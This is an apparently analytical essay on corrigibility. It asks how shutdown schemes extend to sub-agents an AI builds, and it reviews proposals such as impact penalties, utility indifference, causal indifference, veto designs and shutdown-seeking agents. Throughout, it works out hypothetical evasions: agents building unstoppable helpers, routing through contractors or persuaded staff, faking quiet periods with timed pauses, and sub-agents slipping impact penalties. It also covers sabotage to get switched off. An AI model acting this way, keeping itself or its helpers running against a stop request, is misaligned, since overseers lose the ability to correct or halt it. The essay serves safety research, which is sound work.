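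One way to identify a sub-agent is by how it started. Holtman, in *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019), models sub-agents as new physical processes that the agent can start, which avoids a separate definition. In a real factory, though, switching on a lamp also starts a physical process. Nayebi's definition is narrower: the agent has an explicit "spawn" command that starts a new process from source code, model weights or a prompt. Designers can easily attach conditions to that command, but the conditions don't apply if the agent writes the same code to a file and a worker runs it the next morning, because the agent never used the command.

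One legal test is whose authority the helper acts under. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) calls any AI agent that another one creates a "replicant". It uses "collection" for an agent together with all the AI agents whose authority derives from it, including existing agents that take on part of its task. The paper notes that a company has to register a subsidiary, but an AI agent can currently create others without any record of whose authority they act under. A register would be useful for helpers that people have allowed, but not for a copy that the robot started without permission, because that copy has no authority to trace.

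Armstrong's 2016 forum post *Tackling the subagent problem* suggests a test for sub-agents based on their use of information. In its example, an AI wants a paperclip that lies behind one of a hundred doors, and opening one door seals the rest. Someone will announce the right door, but only after the AI has gone to sleep. If the AI leaves behind a robot that opens a random door, it has a 1 per cent chance of getting the paperclip, compared with 100 per cent if the robot listens to the announcement. The difference shows how much the robot does with information that its maker never had, and harder obstacles would allow a finer measurement.

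The table applies the three tests to the factory, assuming that people have allowed the robot to delegate work.

| Helper | Started by a spawn command | Acts on the robot's authority | Uses new information |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Copy on another server | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Rewritten version of the robot | No | Yes | Yes |
| Script that restarts the line | Perhaps | Yes | No |
| Company or hired worker | No | Yes | Yes |
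| Persuaded manager | No | No | Yes |
| Maintenance contract | No | Perhaps | No |

Only the information test includes the persuaded manager, but it would also include anyone who acted on the robot's honest advice. It misses the script, which can keep the line running without any new information. In Armstrong's example, a guard blocks the doors. A robot that has to bargain with the guard must process a great deal of information, but one with a neutron bomb can kill the guard while processing very little. So a low score doesn't mean a helper is harmless. Armstrong expects the test to fail "without something more".

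### Looking for what matters most

Armstrong's earlier post *Detecting agents and subagents* (2015) proposes looking for an agent's effects, because the agent itself could hide in the movements of the solar system or the traffic of the internet. In a snapshot of the world at the moment a superintelligent AI starts running, the agent is whatever part would be most valuable to know about or to change. If that value later jumps from one place to another, the agent may have created a sub-agent.

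Armstrong then considers how an AI could defeat the definition. It could make its behaviour depend on a calculation over the positions of all the atoms in the solar system, so that every atom became important. Armstrong proposes checking whether those atoms would still be important if the AI were absent. The AI could also spread importance over many independent sub-agents, and for this case Armstrong suggests looking for importance that was concentrated and then dispersed.

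A commenter objects that this definition picks out powerful things rather than agents. Armstrong had already accepted that it might pick out something else, as long as that thing mattered a great deal. The definition may be good enough for finding a superintelligence, but it is of little use in the factory example, because the midnight script hardly affects the future of the world and the fuse on the main power line may well matter more than the robot.

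By 2016 Armstrong was arguing that an imperfect definition of a sub-agent would give an AI a reason to build sub-agents that fall just outside it. Suppose designers measure how much influence the AI would still have if someone destroyed it, and require the result to be close to zero. The AI can meet this requirement by building powerful sub-agents that keep all their influence while the AI exists but would carefully undo their past influence if it were destroyed. *The subagent problem is really hard* calls the problem "the core failure of many ideas for AI control".

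### When everything is off

Designers could let the agent build helpers but require that all of them be off at the end. The designers would then need to know what has to be off, which Tyler calls the problem of the agent's identity. People usually think of themselves as ending at the skin, but a machine that builds other machines and hires subcontractors has no such boundary. As a partial remedy, Tyler proposes that the agent treat the machines it makes as its own body tissue and switch them off with itself. It would also keep track of its subcontractors and tell them to stop work, since it can't switch them off.

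This at least treats the hired worker sensibly, but it depends on the agent's records. If the agent has to switch off only the helpers it knows about, and it still wants the work to continue, it could erase its knowledge of them beforehand. The requirement would have to cover the helpers whether or not the agent still knows about them.

*How to Count AIs* (2026) also argues that whether an AI resists shutdown depends on what it considers "itself". The paper proposes tying the AI to a legally defined company, an "A-corp". Lawyers can say exactly whether a company still exists, so researchers can test whether an AI tries to keep its A-corp in existence. The paper doesn't present this as a complete definition of shutdown, and dissolving the company wouldn't stop the script at midnight.

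Designers could instead rely on human judgement. The cleaning robot that chooses its own stopping time T would count as off if a person from before the job began, shown the state of the world at T, would agree that the robot and all its sub-agents and successors were off. Because the judge comes from before the job, the robot gains nothing by changing people's minds along the way. The judge can also recognise kinds of helper that no designer listed. But the robot now has to predict the judge's decision, and it has a reason to build helpers that the judge would overlook. The judge would also still have to decide whether a persuaded manager counts as a sub-agent.

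Even a perfect judge might not change what the robot does. With a time penalty of 0.5 per second, the robot got 97.5 by starting a helper and leaving after five seconds, compared with about 15 for cleaning the floor itself. If having everything off adds at most 1 unit, cleaning the floor itself rises to about 16, and the robot still leaves the helper running. The added reward would have to exceed about 82 units to change the robot's choice.

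### Penalties and the routes they leave open

A large enough penalty fixes that problem only for the routes it covers. Suppose the factory robot loses 20 units for building a helper that intercepts fault reports. It can instead give up 4 units to have a contractor intercept them and end up with 91, which is more than the 80 it gets by leaving the reports alone. If designers penalise contractors too, the robot may give up 6 units to persuade a clerk to misfile the reports, and end up with 89. Raising the penalty for building a helper from 20 to 20,000 doesn't change this, because the robot no longer builds one.

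Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy* describes the same pattern with an AI whose goal is human happiness. The AI plans to give people heroin, and when its programmers penalise that, it turns to other drugs. When they penalise every drug it might administer, it plans to build an external system to administer them, then to pay people to do so, and finally to advertise heroin so that people take it voluntarily. The last three plans replace the AI's own action with that of another system or person.

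Soares and colleagues reject penalties for this reason, including a penalty for constructing new agents without shutdown buttons. They think something has already gone wrong once the agent is searching for a way around, even if everyone expects the search to fail, because the designers are running code that would harm them if it succeeded. They want an agent that never has the incentive to search. They compare adding a penalty to fixing a toaster design that would burn the bread by adding a refrigerating element to compete with the heating coil.

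The best reply is that a crude penalty may be enough for an agent of limited ability. The helper gives the factory robot only 15 extra units, so the robot leaves the reports alone if every route the designers missed would lose it more than that. The robot may also be unable to find those routes. Arbital's argument applies only in a domain too complicated for people to list the alternatives. In noughts and crosses they can check every square, so a ban on playing in the centre leaves no nearly equivalent move. Soares and colleagues themselves say it is straightforward to make simple, less powerful agents shut down at the press of a button.

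For such agents, a list of permitted actions is probably safer than a list of forbidden ones. If a laundry robot can only move two arms over a table, its designers don't need to define "company". But the list has to be short, because allowing the agent to write code or talk freely to people makes most of the helpers listed in the table possible again. As the agent becomes more capable, it can also find routes that it previously couldn't. A commenter on Arbital's article doubts that sensible designers would build a maximiser with ad hoc penalties, since the approach looks doomed for many other reasons. Some later designs try to work without a ban.

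### Penalising influence

Designers could also try to avoid the definition by penalising the agent's influence on the world, whatever means it uses. An impact penalty of this kind compares what has happened with a baseline. *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (2019) considers three:

- The starting state is the simplest baseline, but it counts even the moving hands of a clock as a change.
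- The inaction baseline is the world as it would be if the agent had never acted. An agent might rescue a vase, collect its reward and then dispose of the vase, because without the agent the vase would have been lost.
- The stepwise inaction baseline compares each action with doing nothing for that one step, so an agent that does nothing never incurs a penalty.

The paper's own penalty measures the agent's ability to achieve a set of auxiliary goals, which stands in for its power. For an action a in state s, it adds up

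|Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

over all the auxiliary goals i. Qᵢ is the reward the agent could expect if it took that action and then pursued goal i as well as it could, and ∅ means doing nothing.

Armstrong tested such penalties in 2020 by working out by hand what a robot should do in simple grid worlds. In the first, from a post called *Appendix*, a robot earns reward when any robot reaches a blue button at the end of a long corridor. Teleporters line the corridor, and a robot that reaches one can go anywhere from then on. To stop the robot gaining that power, its designers make reaching a red button the auxiliary goal. The robot can reach this button only by teleporting. Suppose the discount factor is 0.9. When the robot is two moves from a teleporter, it could reach the red button in three moves, so the auxiliary goal has a value of 0.9³, or about 0.73. One move closer, the value is 0.81, and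 the change triggers a penalty. If the penalty is heavy enough, the robot zigzags down the corridor, always staying two moves from the nearest teleporter.

The robot can do better by building a second robot from parts beside it. The first robot stays two moves from a teleporter throughout, so it incurs no penalty. It then does nothing forever, while the second robot walks to the teleporter and jumps to the blue button. If the zigzag takes 20 moves, the building takes 5 and the trip takes 3, the reward of 1 is worth 0.43 instead of 0.12.

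In other worlds, a second robot might help the first reach the red button, which would count as a gain in power. *In theory* gives a program for the second robot that avoids this. The second robot watches the first one's next move and takes itself apart if the first starts pursuing the auxiliary goal. Otherwise, it acts without restriction. The penalty calculation assumes that the first robot pursues the auxiliary goal, so it covers only the case in which the second robot has taken itself apart.

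*Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated* compares three kinds of penalty, and *Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures* adds the general result for the stepwise baseline.

| Penalty | What it measures | Inaction baseline | Stepwise baseline, one step only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Twenty billion questions | Changes in a great many facts about the world | Still works | Sub-agent evades it |
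| Relative reachability | Loss of the agent's ability to reach other states | Still works | Sub-agent evades it |
| Attainable utility | Changes in the agent's ability to achieve auxiliary goals | Sub-agent mostly evades it | Sub-agent evades it |

Under the stepwise baseline, every penalty falls to zero if the agent does nothing once the sub-agent is running. Under the inaction baseline, the result depends on whether the penalty refers to the agent. Twenty billion questions doesn't, so it counts a change no matter who makes it. Attainable utility does, because it measures how much auxiliary reward the agent could get. A sub-agent can grow powerful without changing that amount, but it can't simply press the red button, which would change it. The limit on what the agent is able to do therefore becomes a limit on what the sub-agent actually does. Relative reachability also refers to the agent,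 but it penalises only a loss of ability, and Armstrong finds that a sub-agent doesn't help the agent avoid that penalty.

The first robot avoids the penalty only if it gives up some control over the second. If the second robot would go to the red button when the first robot told it to, its abilities count as the first robot's own. A penalty on gaining power can therefore give an agent a reason to build helpers that ignore its orders, which is a problem if designers were relying on the agent to pass on a stop request.

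Adding the helper's abilities to the penalty would again require a definition of a sub-agent. Armstrong points out that the helper could be as simple as a boulder rolling past the red button, and it makes no sense to ask what would happen if the boulder decided to turn. A ban on sub-agents would not close the loophole either, because if the robot can block itself from turning while it walks, it can pass by the red button without ever being able to reach it.

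### Does comparing with inaction solve it?

Victoria Krakovna, who helped develop relative reachability, replied that nobody should use the stepwise baseline without "inaction rollouts". These compare the outcome if the agent acts and then does nothing for several steps with the outcome if it does nothing from the start. They are meant to catch delayed effects, such as a vase on a conveyor belt smashing five turns later, and would also catch what a sub-agent did later. In Krakovna's view, Armstrong's robot escapes the penalty because its one auxiliary goal is for the robot itself to reach the red button, and the sub-agent never goes there. Designers could add a reward for reaching any state other than the one before the sub-agent existed. Then, if nothing else in the world changed, building a sub-agent would always trigger a penalty.

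Armstrong answered that this requires a general definition of a sub-agent, which may be impossible. Krakovna disagreed, since designers only have to identify the starting state and needn't tell the other states apart. Armstrong also argued that the penalty for building a sub-agent must be larger than the penalty for useful work. Designers will set penalties low enough for the agent to do something, and a sub-agent can control the auxiliary rewards so finely that building one may incur less penalty than almost any safe and useful action.

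Krakovna maintained that the penalty would reflect the sub-agent's actual impact, but conceded that building one could still benefit the agent. With rollouts, the stepwise baseline penalises a driver each time they turn the wheel on a winding road, because doing nothing would mean a crash. If an agent builds a sub-agent and then stops acting, it is in effect judged from then on by the inaction baseline, which doesn't repeat those penalties. Armstrong added that the sub-agent then can't press the red button but can still learn to teleport.

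Krakovna seems to be right that detecting a change from the starting state needs no definition of a sub-agent. But the factory robot also changes the starting state whenever it finishes a part. To penalise building the helper more heavily than finishing a part, designers would need a measure that distinguishes the two. Armstrong's examples show how an agent could build its helper to score well on the attainable-utility measure. Turner, who developed that measure, called the gap between an agent's measured power and its actual power the main open challenge for impact penalties.

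## Making the stop apply to everything the agent builds

If designers can't reliably forbid helpers, they can allow them and try to make every helper stop when its maker does. Under each of the three reward schemes, the factory robot gained 1 unit by leaving out its helper's stop mechanism, and it gained 21 units by doing so when it maximised the factory's output. A repair has to outweigh that gain during the first shift, because that is when the robot designs the helper.

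### Paying for a quiet period

Tyler's quiescent state is a pause between the stop request and the power going off. If the agent's reward during this pause depends on all its delegated work having stopped, the stop can also apply to its helpers. Tyler expects this condition to motivate the agent to make sure it can tell its helpers and subcontractors to stop.

Suppose the robot's ordinary reward ends at a request, but it gets 10 units if the whole factory floor then stays still for ten minutes. If the robot builds a stop mechanism into the helper, it expects 50 + 0.6 × 50 + 0.4 × 10 − 1 = 83 units. Without one, the helper keeps moving and the robot expects 80. Any reward for stillness above 2.5 units is enough to make the mechanism worth including. With time-bounded reward, the still period can come at the end of every run, so any reward above 1 unit is enough.

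The quiet period doesn't help if the robot receives exact compensation for a stop, because every stop is then worth 50 and the robot loses nothing if the helper disrupts the quiet period.

The main weakness is that the quiet period ends. A helper that freezes for ten minutes and then goes back to work earns the robot the full 10 units. If a timed pause takes only half a unit to build, the robot expects 83.5 and prefers it to a real stop mechanism. The robot that maximises output has a much stronger incentive to build a timed pause. If the pause loses the helper 1 unit of output and the robot also counts the quiet reward, the robot expects 50 + 30 + 0.4 × (10 + 49) = 103.6. Tyler only hopes that a machine doing nothing when people switch it off will continue to do nothing. Tyler also recommends switching such machines off regularly for inspection, which could reveal the paused helper, but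 expects owners to resist this because the machines are so useful.

Somebody also has to measure whether activity has stopped, and a motion sensor on the factory floor can't detect what a subcontractor is doing across town. *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* suggests using property as the boundary, so that "stop" means very little motion and energy use in the parts of the world that the agent owns. Holtman, who wrote the paper, gives the example of an agent that subsidises a hobby club whose members build petrol engines. After a stop, the agent can end the subsidy, but it isn't clear whether it may disband the club, or whether it has to stop members who want to carry on with their own money.

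### Control that the agent wants anyway

Holtman expects capable agents to prefer helpers they can control, even if control uses more resources. An agent in an unpredictable world doesn't know which sub-goals it will have next week, so it gains from being able to stop a helper and give it another job. Suppose there is a one-in-ten chance that a customer changes an order, and that redirecting the helper would then save 20 units. Control is worth 2 units on average, so the agent gives up 1 unit to have it.

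In a more predictable factory, the robot no longer has this reason to want control of the helper. If the chance of a changed order is one in thirty, control is worth only 0.67 units. The larger problem is that the robot gains control for itself. If only the robot can send the helper a stop signal, it has to do so before it shuts down, and under reward removal it gains nothing by doing so. A quiet reward could give the robot a reason to send the signal.

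Holtman also suggests making stoppable parts the cheapest on the market. The price difference has to exceed what the agent gains from an unstoppable helper. That is just over 1 unit for a robot under one of the reward schemes, but over 21 for the robot that maximises output. The robot must also be unable to remove the stop function from a cheap part after buying it. If the stoppable part saves 25 units and disabling the function uses up 2, the output-maximising robot will buy the part and disable the function. The method seems better suited to motors and control units than to software, which an agent can write or copy for almost nothing.

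Holtman's simulations cover only a few toy worlds, but a separate proof shows that a compensated agent obeys its stop button in a broad range of possible worlds. The proof doesn't cover the condition on sub-agents. Holtman assumes that the agent's own incentive for control will be enough to meet it.

### A second assembly line

In Holtman's simulations, a compensated agent without that wish runs a car factory and gets 2 units of reward for each petrol car and 1 for each electric car. People later press a button that changes the reward for petrol cars to −2. The agent can build a second petrol line with either a helper that obeys the agent's stop signals or one that never stops. If both helpers use the same resources, the agent is indifferent between them.

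Holtman then adds a penalty of 10,000 for any situation where the agent could no longer reach a minimum score after the button is pressed. An unstoppable line making ten petrol cars a step would then lower the agent's score by 20 each step, and making electric cars could raise it by only 10. The agent therefore builds the stoppable line. But the score counts only finished cars. If the second line makes petrol engines instead, an unstoppable one doesn't trigger the penalty, and none of the simulated agents has a reason to avoid building it.

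The result also seems to depend on where the stop signal comes from. Holtman calculates the compensation from the state of the world when people press the button. If a line responded to the button directly, it would already be stopping at that point, and the compensation would be smaller. Unless the agent could restart the line, the agent would prefer a line that didn't respond to the button, at least without the penalty.

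Another version gives the agent only 90 per cent of the compensation, so that some of the consequences of a stop still matter to it before the stop happens. In the two-shift factory, suppose designers score a stop at zero if the helper stops too and at −1,000 if the helper keeps running. Full compensation is 50 in the first case and 1,050 in the second, so both outcomes are worth 50 to the agent.

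| Share of compensation paid | Value of a stop, stoppable helper | Value of a stop, unstoppable helper | Worth of the stop mechanism | Worth of preventing a request |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | 50 | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| 99% | 49.5 | 39.5 | 4 | 0.2 |
| 90% | 45 | −55 | 40 | 2 |

The last two columns allow for the 0.4 chance of a request, and the last one assumes a stoppable helper. At 99 per cent, the robot includes the mechanism and has very little reason to resist a stop. Holtman found the same trade-off in the simulation, where the agent with 90 per cent compensation avoided the unstoppable line but lobbied a little to delay the press of the stop button. The resistance grows if something goes wrong, which is when people most need to request a stop. At 90 per cent, a robot that discovers that its helper can't stop would give up as much as 42 units to prevent a request.

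An agent can also replace itself with a successor that has no compensation scheme. In another simulation, a visitor offers the agent extra petrol cars to do this, and it refuses four but accepts six. With a penalty of 10,000 for any change to its reward function, it refuses 5,004 and accepts 5,006, since 5,000 cars at 2 units each cancel the penalty. Holtman warns that a very large penalty would make the agent devote a lot of resources to protection from unlikely dangers such as giant meteorites. It would also make the agent easy to blackmail, because the agent would give up a few cars in response to even an implausible threat to alter its reward function.

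### What indifference leaves out

In *Human Control*, Carey and Everitt (2023) count a system as shut down only if its sub-agents have shut down too. Their model therefore separates the agent's decision to obey from the shutdown itself. In the model, the agent makes some choices, people decide whether to request a stop, and the agent then decides whether to obey.

They call an agent "shutdown instructable" if it meets three conditions:

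- *Obedience*: if people requested a stop, the whole system would certainly shut down.
- *Vigilance*: people do request a stop whenever, given what they know, stopping would be better for them than letting the agent continue.
- *Caution*: the expected result of stopping is no worse for people than a neutral level, set at zero.

Together, these conditions guarantee that people don't lose on average by using the agent. Whenever continuing looks worse than stopping, a vigilant person asks for a stop, and the whole system obeys. The average result is therefore at least as good as always stopping, and caution ensures that always stopping averages zero or above. Without caution, an agent could make itself indispensable, so that people never wanted to stop it.

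Obedience includes how a robot would respond to requests that people never make. Otherwise, a robot could build an unstoppable helper, make sure nobody had a reason to complain, and still count as obedient because it had never disobeyed a request.

Carey and Everitt prove that utility indifference produces a weaker form of this property, which covers only requests that people actually make. Their proof assumes that the agent can still obey after making whichever first choice is best for its task if no request comes. The unstoppable helper violates this assumption. It is the best first choice because it saves the robot 1 unit, but afterwards the robot can no longer shut the whole system down.

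An alternative called causal indifference, which they take from a 2016 proposal by Jessica Taylor, fills this gap. The agent considers two cases, one in which people request a stop and one in which they don't, and treats each as fixed from outside. It then maximises

task reward if there is no request − k × (chance that anything is still running if there is one).

The agent can't gain by influencing the request, because both cases count in full whatever it does. But it does have to prepare for a stop. With k at 10, the factory robot's choice looks like this:

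| Helper | No request | Request | Sum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| With stop mechanism | 99 | 0 | 99 |
| Without | 100 | −10 | 90 |

Under utility indifference, the robot's first choice depends only on the "no request" column, so it prefers to leave the mechanism out. With causal indifference, any k above 1 is enough here. In general, k must exceed whatever the agent could gain from an unstoppable helper. Carey and Everitt prove that a large enough k makes the agent shutdown instructable if at least one fully obedient course of action exists and the agent's best plans are cautious and leave people vigilant.

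Much depends on the assumption about vigilance, because causal indifference gives the agent no reason to keep people informed. If the helper happened to lose fault reports, the robot wouldn't give up anything to recover them. The robot also prepares just as thoroughly for a stop that has a one-in-a-million chance of happening as for one that is likely.

Carey and Everitt also consider imposing all three conditions as hard limits and letting the agent maximise its task reward within them. This works by definition. But vigilance and caution depend on what is actually good for people, and if designers could specify that, they could make it the agent's goal instead.

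### Giving each case a veto

Another design gives the agent two internal optimisers, one for each case. Its proponents call them "subagents", but they are parts of the agent, not helpers that it builds. The task part acts as if nobody will press the button and maximises the task score. The shutdown part acts as if people will certainly press it and maximises a separate shutdown score. Either part can veto any action, in which case the agent takes a default action.

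| Plan for the first shift | Task score | Shutdown score | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Do nothing (default) | 0 | 0 | Happens after a veto |
| Work, with an unstoppable helper | 100 | −50 | Shutdown part refuses |
| Work, with a stoppable helper | 99 | 5 | Both parts can agree |

The shutdown part would still veto an unstoppable helper even if it were worth 1,000 units to the task part. Under causal indifference, a gain of that size would outweigh a small k. The veto also covers later generations, because a helper that might build its own unstoppable helper would also have a poor shutdown score.

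Both parts favor a helper that reads the button correctly. The task part expects the reading to be "not pressed" and the shutdown part expects "pressed", so both rate a faulty sensor as bad. Because of these expectations, each part is also willing to give up all influence over what happens if the button turns out the other way. Once the agent learns the button's state, the part that expected that state takes control.

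Choosing the default action is difficult. If doing nothing already gets the best possible shutdown score, the shutdown part can veto everything and the robot never works. To avoid this, the 5 units in the table could be for an orderly shutdown, which an idle robot doesn't carry out. A dangerous default is worse. If a veto left the line running unattended, with a shutdown score of −60, the shutdown part would accept the unstoppable helper at −50.

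The veto also doesn't determine which acceptable plan the parts choose. Suppose the robot could spend much of the shift testing the helper's stop mechanism, for a task score of 60 and a shutdown score of 8. Both parts prefer this to the default, and the shutdown part can threaten to refuse any plan that gives it a lower score. Designers would probably want the task part to have most of the bargaining power, but it is hard to see how they could arrange that while the shutdown part has a real veto.

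The parts' false certainty about the button creates other problems. Someone could offer the robot 1 unit now in return for 50 if people press the button. The task part accepts because it is certain that the robot will never have to pay, and the shutdown part doesn't object if its score ignores the factory's earnings. With a 0.4 chance of a press, the factory expects to lose 20 units for a gain of 1. The robot might also destroy the button as a side effect of its work, because each part believes that the button's state is already settled. So the veto is better at keeping successors stoppable than at preserving people's ability to request a stop.

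If people can press the button at many times, the design needs a part for each time. With a hundred parts, each with an independent 1 per cent chance of rejecting a plan, 63 per cent of plans would be rejected. Parts for neighbouring times would usually agree, so the real figure should be lower. But a part that is certain of a stop tomorrow may still reject an investment that pays off next week, depending on what its shutdown score counts.

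### The weight of later goals

People may want to give an agent a different goal instead of stopping it, and any agents it builds should accept that change too. Suppose the factory robot makes parts, and there is a 90 per cent chance that people will reassign it to cleaning. Designers could require it to build only helpers that accept the same reassignment.

The robot can get around this without building a helper. Bolting the machines down in a layout useful only for making parts has much the same effect as handing the line to a helper that will only ever make parts. The requirement therefore has to cover the robot's choices in general. One choice in the table has nothing to do with successors.

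| Option | Parts score | Cleaning score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Build a helper that only makes parts | 100 | 0 |
| Build a helper that people can reassign | 100 if they don't, otherwise 0 | 100 if they do, otherwise 0 |
| Ruin the building to make slightly more parts | 101 | −1,000,000 |

A robot that cares only about parts ruins the building. Telling it to keep its options open may not help, because it could ruin the building and keep a helper that can later choose between cleaning scores of −1,000,000 and −999,000. That leaves a wider range of outcomes open than the harmless helper does.

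More generally, if designers require that giving the agent an additional option never makes the expected outcome worse, the agent must give some weight, from the start, to every goal that people might later give it. If it gave one goal no weight, it would choose a new option that was slightly better for its other goals and disastrous for that one. Adding that option would make the expected outcome much worse if people were likely to assign the ignored goal.

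The weight on the cleaning score can be very small if the only danger is a disaster. Suppose the robot adds w times its cleaning score to its parts score. The reassignable helper is then worth 10 + 90w, and ruining the building is worth 101 − 1,000,000w, so the robot prefers the helper if w is above about 0.00009. But if the damage lowered the cleaning score only to −100, w would have to be above about 0.48.

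A compensated agent is indifferent because it gives the later goal no weight before the change. Adding a small weight w isn't enough, because the robot would still score 100 by remaining on parts and only 100w by being reassigned, so it would resist. Causal indifference and the veto avoid this conflict by counting the later goal from the beginning while treating the change as something the agent can't influence. Designers need to add only one such goal for a single off switch, but the list becomes very long if people might later want almost anything.

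### Penalising unstoppable helpers

*Corrigibility Transformation*, by Rubi Hudson, takes a different route and proves a result about newly created agents. The basic method rewrites the agent's goal in three steps:

1. Designers let the agent refuse stop requests at no cost. The factory robot then has no reason to disable its button, because refusing is easier.
2. For each action, the agent estimates its long-term reward under the old goal if it refused every request. This is 100 for leaving the button alone and 95 for disabling it.
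3. The agent receives that estimate as its reward as soon as it chooses the action, whether or not it refuses requests, plus a small bonus for accepting them. It ignores all later reward.

With a bonus of 1, the robot gets 101 for leaving the button alone and accepting requests, 100 for leaving it alone and refusing them, and 96 for disabling it and accepting them. It therefore leaves the button working and accepts a stop. It still rates actions with good long-term results more highly, so it can plan ahead, but it has no later reward to protect.

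The extension covers sub-agents, successors and anything they build in turn. The agent can now refuse requests on its helpers' behalf too, so in step 2 a stoppable helper no longer looks worse merely because people might stop it. Designers also penalize any action that creates an agent without the same property. The penalty must exceed the largest possible difference between two totals under the old goal. If the robot's totals lie between 0 and 100, a penalty of 101 is enough. Building an unstoppable helper then scores −1 before the bonus, compared with 99 for building a stoppable one.

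Hudson proves that an agent with the resulting goal accepts updates, never favours creating agents that lack this property, and performs as well as it would with the penalised goal until the first request. It may still perform worse than it would with the original goal. The factory robot, for example, gives up 1 unit for the stop mechanism, as it does with the penalised goal. The theorem assumes that the original goal places no value on its own survival and that the world responds the same way to agents with different goals.

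The strongest assumption is that designers already know every action that creates an unstoppable agent, which brings back the problem of defining a sub-agent. *Corrigibility Transformation* suggests that, for now, the list of penalized actions could consist of those that train a neural network on a goal that resists updates. A robot that persuades a clerk to keep the line running would escape the penalty. Because the robot still ranks actions by their value under the old goal, it would rank this unlisted action as highly as before.

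The method also requires giving the robot the power to refuse a stop, which is risky if training fails to make it prefer accepting. Small gains, such as those from the button's wiring, remain a problem because the estimate in step 2 includes them.

### Making helpers inherit the rules

Nayebi's design leaves less to the agent's choice, because every helper the agent starts through a "spawn" command inherits the agent's objectives. The five objectives, in order of priority, are waiting for human approval, keeping the off switch usable, telling the truth, limiting irreversible effects and doing the task. The agent maximises a weighted sum of them, with weights far enough apart that task reward can't outweigh the safety objectives. The agent also has to wait for approval before starting a helper, as it does before any other action.

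Nayebi makes the inheritance part of the command's definition, and so shows only what follows if everything the agent starts has the same objectives, not that the agent would choose to build stoppable helpers. This rule is reasonable where people control the platform that helpers run on, but it doesn't cover helpers the agent creates some other way. The objective of limiting irreversible effects might not prevent them, because it compares each action with a single step of inaction, and Armstrong's sub-agents evaded every impact penalty that used this comparison.

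Nayebi's main theorem for agents that spawn others allows for mistakes in learning and planning. Over T rounds, the chance that the agent acts without approval, lies or does something irreversible is at most

(planning error + 4 × model error / (1 − γ)) × C × (1 + 1/γ + … + 1/γᵀ⁻¹).

Model error is how far the agent's learned objectives can differ from the intended ones in a round, and planning error is how far its plan falls short of the best one. Larger safety margins between the weights make C smaller.

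The theorem has a restrictive condition. Each margin must exceed 2Mγ / (1 − γ), where M is the sum of the four safety weights plus the largest possible contribution from the task. One of the margins is always smaller than α₄, the weight on limiting irreversible effects. Since α₄ is the smallest of the four safety weights, M is more than 4α₄. The condition can therefore hold only if α₄ exceeds 8α₄γ / (1 − γ), so γ must be below 1/9. Including the other margins lowers the limit to 1/11.

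With γ at 0.09, reward two rounds away counts for less than 1 per cent of its value, so the guarantee applies only to agents that hardly look ahead. Such agents have little reason to resist a stop. The bound also grows very quickly with the number of rounds. Over five rounds, the last factor is about 16,700, so the errors would have to be tiny for the bound to rule anything out.

Designers could instead check each successor, but Nayebi proves that no program can decide, for every possible agent and environment, whether the agent will ever break the rules. Such a program could also solve the halting problem, which is to decide whether an arbitrary computer program will ever finish, and that is known to be impossible. The proof doesn't rule out verifying a particular simple design, and Nayebi shows that checking a limited number of steps is feasible. However, a helper could behave well for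 all the checked steps and misbehave afterwards, unless the platform ends its run at that point.

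## Two other schemes: shutdown as the goal, and neutrality about its timing

The schemes so far start with an agent that gains by continuing to run, and change the reward it gets around the time of shutdown. Two other proposals change how the agent values shutdown. One makes shutdown the agent's only goal, and the other gives the agent no preference about when it shuts down.

### An agent that wants to be off

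Goldstein and Robinson's *Shutdown-Seeking AI* proposes an agent whose only final goal is to be shut down. People prevent the agent from shutting itself down and offer to switch it off once it has finished a job, so it does the job to get shut down. A fixed reward for shutting down had to compete with the reward for the task, but this agent doesn't value the task itself.

Suppose the factory robot gets −1 for every hour it runs and zero once it is off. The operators switch it off at the end of the second eight-hour shift, so working normally gives it a total of −16. The robot has no reason to disable its button, because every extra hour would lower that total.

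Goldstein and Robinson claim three benefits, one of which is that shutdown is easier to define than human flourishing. It could mean that the agent's use of computing power falls below some threshold. Trainers could reward the agent for pressing a shutdown button, whatever its job. But the agent might learn to care about the button instead of the shutdown, which would give it a reason to disconnect the button and then press it without shutting down.

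They also expect an agent whose goal is shutdown to be less prone to endless precautions. An agent that has to make a thousand paperclips can never be sure that it has succeeded, so it keeps checking and making spares, whereas an agent that has shut down can't do anything more. It could still take precautions beforehand, such as disempowering anyone who might interrupt its attempt, but Goldstein and Robinson argue that a simple attempt to shut down is more likely to succeed than a fight with people. An agent that wants only a temporary shutdown might still set up defences to protect itself while it is off, and one that wants a permanent shutdown might, as a commenter on their draft points out, make sure that nobody is left to restart it.

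### A button that only a dangerous agent can reach

The third claimed benefit is a tripwire. Suppose operators worry that an agent will learn to hack, so they keep its shutdown button in a safe with a cryptographic lock and open the safe in exchange for work. If the agent learns to break the lock, it uses that ability to reach the button and shut itself down.

*Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (Conitzer, 2026) develops this into a design with two sandboxes, one inside the other. The outer sandbox is as strong as people can make it, while the inner one is deliberately weak and has a simple off button just outside it. The agent's main goal is to shut itself down by pressing the button, quickly and without disturbing anything else. If it can't, its secondary goal is to be helpful.

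Every dangerous ability needs its own way out of the inner sandbox. For unrestricted internet access, designers could set up a web page that shuts the agent down as soon as the agent visits it. For manipulation, they could set puzzles about what other people are thinking, easy enough that an agent would solve them before it could manipulate its operators.

Conitzer also gives an informal theorem about when this works. Put ability on a single scale where 80 is dangerous and 60 is enough to leave the inner sandbox. If people test agents at 50, 70 and 90 in that order, the agent at 70 switches itself off, and they never build the one at 90. This requires four things:

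- Every dangerous ability has an easier exit.
- People test an agent between the exit and the danger before they build anything stronger.
- That agent leaves and presses the button at once.
- People then stop building stronger agents.

A jump from 55 to 85 would skip the warning, and a company that wanted its agent back might strengthen the inner sandbox. Conitzer presents the theorem to show how much has to go right.

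The valve could also open at a bad time. People might depend on an agent for years before a new discovery lets it solve the puzzle. Conitzer therefore prefers puzzles that an agent either solves immediately or never solves.

### Damage as a way to get switched off

Soares and colleagues rejected agents that want to be off because such agents would manipulate people into switching them off. The factory robot could do this easily by breaking its gripper as soon as it starts. If the operators take two hours to notice and switch it off, it ends with −2 instead of −16.

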